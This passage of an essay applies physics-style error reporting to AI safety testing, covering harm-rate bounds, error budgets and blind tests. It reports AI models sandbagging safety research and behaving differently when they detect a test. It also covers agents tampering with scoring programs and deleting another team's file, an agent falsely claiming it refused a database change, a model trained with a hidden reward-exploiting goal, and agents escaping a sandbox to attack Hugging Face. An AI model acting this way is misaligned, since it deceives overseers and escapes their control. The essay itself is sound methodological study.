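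The bias can also go the other way. A model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may do things it would avoid in real life, so k could be larger than h, and testers may not know whether to adjust the measured rate up or down. They can count the runs in which the model says it is being tested, but it may recognise a test without saying so.

Testers can look for this bias by rerunning a scenario with changes. In an invented example, a model assigned to fix software attacks another company's server in 20 of 100 runs. The testers then repeat the runs with an added statement that the company is real and unrelated to any test.

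If the model attacked only because it thought the scenario was an exercise, telling it that the scenario is real should make attacks rarer. An unchanged attack rate would be evidence against that explanation, though the model may not believe the testers.

If a newer model attacks in only five of 100 runs, but its output more often mentions being tested, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising the test. Thousands more runs would measure both rates precisely but would not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to change how realistic the scenario seems while keeping everything else the same, or compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

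### When a model runs the experiment

AI agents can run experiments as well as be tested in them, as they did in the effort to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. This could introduce another bias, because an agent might do worse work on some kinds of research without saying so. In an invented example, a laboratory gives a model the same 200 coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as research to improve AI capabilities. The model completes 50 tasks (25%) under the first description and 80 (40%) under the second. Even if the laboratory treats the two scores as independent, the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

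An open refusal would do less damage to an experiment than a hidden drop in effort, because researchers can see a refusal and leave it out of the results.

If a laboratory asks such a model to build and test a new safety method, the method may fail because the idea is bad or because the model did a poor job. Comparing it with a method the model worked on properly has the same fault as comparing a badly tuned program with a well-tuned one. Repeating the experiment with the same model and instructions would reproduce the bias each time.

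Researchers could borrow from blind analysis by describing the task without stating its purpose, though a capable model might guess the purpose from the code. They can also measure the gap on matched tasks, as in the example, but they would have to repeat the check for each new model, since it may behave differently from the last.

### A preregistered survey and a blind audit

Some safety researchers already use safeguards that go beyond error bars. Navaie preregistered a survey of at least 30 randomly sampled alignment papers, with two people answering five yes-or-no questions about each paper. The ten papers described earlier were a pilot that Navaie coded alone, and the full survey was still in progress when Navaie's paper appeared.

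It is hard to tell how common preregistration is in AI testing. Ghosh and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, perhaps only because nobody had supplied the links.

A 2025 experiment came closer to the blind analysis used in physics. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three of the teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not.

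Because the organisers had planted the hidden goal, they could check whether each team was right. The physicists on LUX used planted signals in a similar way. In an ordinary safety audit, nobody knows whether a model that passes has a hidden goal. But one model and four teams are too few to establish how often audits succeed. Even if the teams had worked under equal conditions, the 95% Wilson interval for three successes out of four would run from 30% to 95%. That interval would also apply only to hidden goals like the planted one, and a goal that arises by accident during training might be harder to find.

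## What physics-style reporting would change in safety claims

A safety claim is a claim that a model's rate of some harmful behaviour, or its dangerous capability, is below a certain level. Developers often support such a claim with a clean test, in which the model received hundreds of dangerous requests and never gave a harmful answer. A physicist who searched for a particle and found nothing would publish an upper limit. The equivalent limit for a clean safety test can change more than tenfold depending on how the testers wrote the prompts and graded the answers.

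### No failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Suppose that a model answers a test of this size without a single harmful output. If its true rate of harmful answers is p and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing was (1 − p)^520. A model with a rate of 1% would pass only 0.5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result on n prompts has a 5% chance:

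> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

> p ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives no harmful answers to n test prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For 520 prompts, the limit is about 0.6%, or one harmful answer in 173.

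Suppose the testers made the 520 prompts from 26 templates, with 20 variants of each. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so the prompts are not independent. Qiu's correction for maths problems from shared templates applies here too. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the correction divides the effective sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

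The testers also used an AI judge. If it catches 80% of harmful answers, a clean result puts an upper limit only on the rate of answers the judge would flag, and the testers have to divide that limit by 0.8 to get the limit for all harmful answers.

| What the testers allow for | Effective number of prompts | Upper bound on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, perfect judge | 520 | 0.6% |
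| Assumed correlation of 0.5 within templates | About 50 | 6.1% |
| The same correlation, and an assumed catch rate of 80% | About 50 | 7.6% |

The correlation matters most, and it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.74 in the benchmarks Qiu studied. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often AI agents damaged a simulated company's database and found a correlation of 0.21 between repeated runs of the same task. Repeated runs differ from prompt variants, but if the variants had the same correlation, the second bound would fall to 2.9%.

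The bound also depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a weak template draws a harmful answer with about half its variants and a sound template never does. The test is then effectively a test of 26 templates. By the rule of three, up to 11.5% of templates could be weak, so the rate of harmful answers could be up to 5.8%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary smoothly between templates, gives only 3.2% for the same correlation. The 6.1% is rough, but each of these methods gives a bound at least five times the first one.

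Testers can measure the judge's catch rate on answers that humans have already found harmful. If the judge caught 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from 67% to 89%. Using the lower end would raise the final bound from 7.6% to 9.0%.

### Which harm rates a benchmark can rule out

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turned this reasoning into a rule for planning tests. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours a harm rate of p/2 over a rate of p. The answer is the ratio of the chances of a clean result under the two rates:

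> likelihood ratio = ( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )^n

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the result is hardly evidence at all. The number of independent prompts that a tester needs grows as the harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate, p | Model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | Clean result favours p/2 by 10 to 1 | By 100 to 1 |
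|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur compared these figures with the sizes of eight benchmarks, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a test that finds no harmful answers cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to rely on other evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark. At a rate of 1 in 72,000, a service that answered a million relevant requests a day would still produce about 14 harmful answers daily.

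Kaur's reassuring conclusion about common harms holds only if the prompts are approximately independent. In the template example, a model with a harm rate of 1% would pass about 61% of the time, even though 520 prompts is well above the required 299. The number of prompts needed also depends on the choice to compare p with p/2, since distinguishing p from zero takes about half as many.

Skilled attackers can supply much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to shift the odds that much. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate therefore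 means little until the team has also tried the method on a model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, because the attacker chooses each one after seeing the last answer.

Developers seldom publish enough for readers to make these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and trials. It was for Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. That gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

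### An error budget for one claim

An upper bound from the rule of three accounts only for chance. Testers could also list the systematic errors that might affect a safety claim, as the muon collaboration did for its magnetic ring. Forde and Paganini suggest measuring the effects of nuisance parameters, such as the dataset or the training settings, on data separate from the main test. They expect this to involve judgment calls, and think coarse, cautious estimates are good enough until researchers agree on better methods.

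In a claim about one finished model, the initial weights and training settings are fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the test. Suppose a developer gives a model 2,000 independent requests for dangerous help and finds 40 harmful answers, a rate of 2.0% with a statistical error of 0.3 percentage points. The systematic errors below are also invented, and each is what remains after the developer has corrected any known bias.

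| Source of error | Counterpart in physics | How to estimate it | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mistakes | Detector calibration | Human grades on a random sample | 0.3 |
| Wording of requests | Choice of selection rules | Several wordings of each request | 0.4 |
| Temperature and access route | Running conditions | Reruns with one setting changed | 0.2 |
| Mix of requests | Model of how particles form | Comparison with records of real use | 0.5 |
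| **Total, in quadrature** | | | **0.7** |

The developer would then publish

> 2.0 ± 0.3 (stat) ± 0.7 (syst) %

If company policy required a rate below 3%, counting both errors could change the decision. The model passes with the statistical error alone, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.5%, but fails with both errors, which raise the bound to 3.3%.

Nobody knows how large the effect of evaluation awareness is, and it may push the result in one direction, so it shouldn't be included in the quadrature sum. The developer can instead state how a specific assumption would change the result. If the model recognised 60% of the tests and was a tenth as likely to misbehave in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 2.0% would mean a true rate of about 4.3%.

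The mix of requests can also be hard to estimate. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the users' requests. This does not prove that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers, since most people in the sample were ordinary users. A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kind of request tested, and a claim about other requests needs evidence linking them to the tested ones.

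Human grades may not fully correct a judge either. One family of models in Khurdi's experiment made a database change that required approval but stated that it had refused. Anyone who graded only the written record would have counted those runs as safe. Khurdi detected the damage by comparing the database before and after each run.

### A blind safety test

Physicists hide an answer so that they can't steer towards it, and safety testers could do the same with the help of an outside organiser:

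1. The testers publish the claim, the scoring rule, the reasons for excluding a run and the pass mark.
2. The organiser keeps the prompts secret from the developer and gives each model a code name.
3. The organiser mixes in answers from a model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable.
4. Graders score every answer without knowing which model produced it.
5. The testers use the known answers to correct the scores, fix the error budget and then ask for the names.
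6. They publish the result, and label any later change to the analysis.

If graders miss most of the planted harmful answers, a clean result means little.

The pass mark has to include the number of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 1%, testers need 299 independent prompts with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two, and they must choose among these options before testing. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-prompt test, but if the developer can discard a failed test and commission another, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%.

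Khurdi's study shows how setting a standard in advance can limit what a researcher claims. Before testing a new group of models, Khurdi decided to treat one statistic as confirmed only if at least eight combinations of model and task caused damage. Five did, so Khurdi reported the estimate as underpowered, even though it was broadly consistent with earlier results.

Blinded graders may still recognise a model's style, because organisers can remove names from the answers but can't easily remove habits of phrasing. Blinding the graders also doesn't prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

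NIST's programme of tests on hidden data covers part of this design. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with "measures of uncertainty". The programme began with three tests and results from one model. Its road map sets no pass mark and does not mention hiding the models' identities from the analysts. The tests are also not about safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first ones concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and people should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected a poor result could stay out.

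Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, keeps its benchmark questions private. In its public contests, people attack models without knowing which ones they are.

### Do 0.8% and 4.1% differ?

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the rates at which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent might tamper with the scoring program or free up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often, at 4.1%.

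Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and Astra's 0.8% would come from a single run. Fable's 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have had more than five runs.

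The uncertainty on the gap between Astra's and Fable's cheating rates depends on which scenarios they cheated in. Suppose for simplicity that each scenario had five runs, Astra cheated once in one scenario, and Fable cheated once in each of five. Fable's rate would be 4.0%. If Astra's scenario is one of Fable's five, the gap is 3.2 ± 1.5 points, or 2.1 standard errors. If it is a different scenario, the gap is 3.2 ± 1.9 points, or 1.7 standard errors.

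Even the first version is weak evidence, because the models differ in only four scenarios. If each of those four were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one 12.5% of the time. Fable could also have reached 4.0% by cheating in every run of a single scenario, in which case the whole difference would come from that scenario.

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The interval excludes 0.8%, but that isn't enough to show a real difference because Astra's rate is uncertain too. To compare Astra and Fable, a reader needs both models' results for each scenario and the number of runs behind them. The error should then be calculated from how much the difference between the two models varies across scenarios, or across the 11 environments if scenarios in the same environment are related.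 Since Astra was the best of 20 models, some of its lead may also be luck. Gray Swan publishes results by environment, so outsiders can do part of this analysis.

Even without physics-style error reporting, Astra clearly cheated less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a rate of 62.8%. But this difference applies only to the kind of task tested. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extended the results to high-stakes settings, which requires separate evidence.

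Raw counts make it easier to compare models' rates. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays results from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). If the runs were independent, that gap is 0.7 standard errors. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8% was 3.1 standard errors below GPT-5.4's, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. Repeated runs of the same task would weaken both conclusions.

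### What the rules ask for

Official guidance has begun to cover uncertainty, but mostly in general terms. The European Union's code of practice is one way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers must define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin covers several systematic errors, since it must allow for weak test methods, including failure to draw out a model's full abilities, and for safeguards that people might get around. However, developers may express their risk estimates in words, so they can comply without publishing an interval. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

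In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers how to set a test's goals, run the test, and analyse and report the results. It focuses on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to how models behave. In a public comment, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to widen that scope and treat reliability as a main goal of testing.

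Outsiders can't assess the statistical requirements of a separate US framework for voluntary testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to release key documents about it.

Canada's advice is the most specific about statistics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals", but sets no minimum sample size. Because an AI judge can introduce systematic errors, it recommends that humans check a sample of the judge's grades. It also tells evaluators to hold back some test data and disclose conflicts of interest.

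The Canadian post gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions, and says that if their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer one. That conclusion is right here, although overlap is a poor test when both models answer the same questions. Even if the second model correctly answered all 83 questions that the first got right, plus four more, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

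There is less guidance for the tests that matter most to severe risks. The July 2026 best practices from the international network NAAIMES exclude attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents, although the network says many of the practices also apply to agents. They also do not cover how to interpret results.

### Cost, false precision and slower warnings

Stricter reporting can require a lot of testing. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent prompts, and each run of an agent can take hours. Khurdi's most capable model caused damage on one task in five of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 18 runs.

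Much of this reporting takes little extra work, because a developer already knows how many prompts it used, how many templates they came from and how many answers failed. Human grading and repeated runs cost more, and Canada's guidance sensibly asks for disclosure in proportion to a system's potential impact. A developer that can't afford to run 30,000 prompts can still publish the weaker limit that its test supports.

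False precision is a stronger objection. The 0.7-point systematic error in the invented budget depends on several judgments, and readers may mistake it for a measurement. Physicists face the same problem. For example, OPERA's detailed error budget did not include a loose cable. Testers can reduce the risk by showing the bound under different assumptions, as in the template example, and by listing what they left out. Developers could also game a rigid template, and the Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid rules may encourage this.

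Physics-style standards could also delay warnings. Particle physicists wait for five sigma because a false discovery would mislead their colleagues, but waiting for that much evidence of danger could leave a harmful model in use. The standard should depend on which mistake is worse. Kaur gives a formula for the case in which someone must decide whether to release a model:

> required shift in odds = prior odds that the model is unsafe × (cost of an unsafe release / cost of a needless delay)

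If the prior odds that a model is safe are even and an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, a clean test must shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. The same imbalance justifies acting on a warning long before anyone is sure it is correct. Rosenfeld's advice about small peaks suggests publishing weak warnings, labelling them as provisional and repeating the experiment. In a blind test, the organiser could watch for dangerous behaviour and stop the test under rules agreed in advance.

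### When one failure is enough

Safety claims about whether something can happen at all do not need a rate. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed its involvement. That one event disproves any claim that such agents could not escape, and an error bar would add nothing. A thousand runs without an escape could not have proved the claim, because a rare failure could easily not occur in that many runs.

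Someone still has to verify the failure, because a judge's mistake or a faulty test environment can produce a false alarm. If a verification procedure confirms every real failure and 1 in 100 false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the failure is real by 100.

A verified failure shows that a problem can occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. One harmful answer in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% interval for the rate of about 0.005% to 1.1%. The same result can even be evidence for a lower harm rate. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the result favours 0.5% by nearly seven to one, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times.
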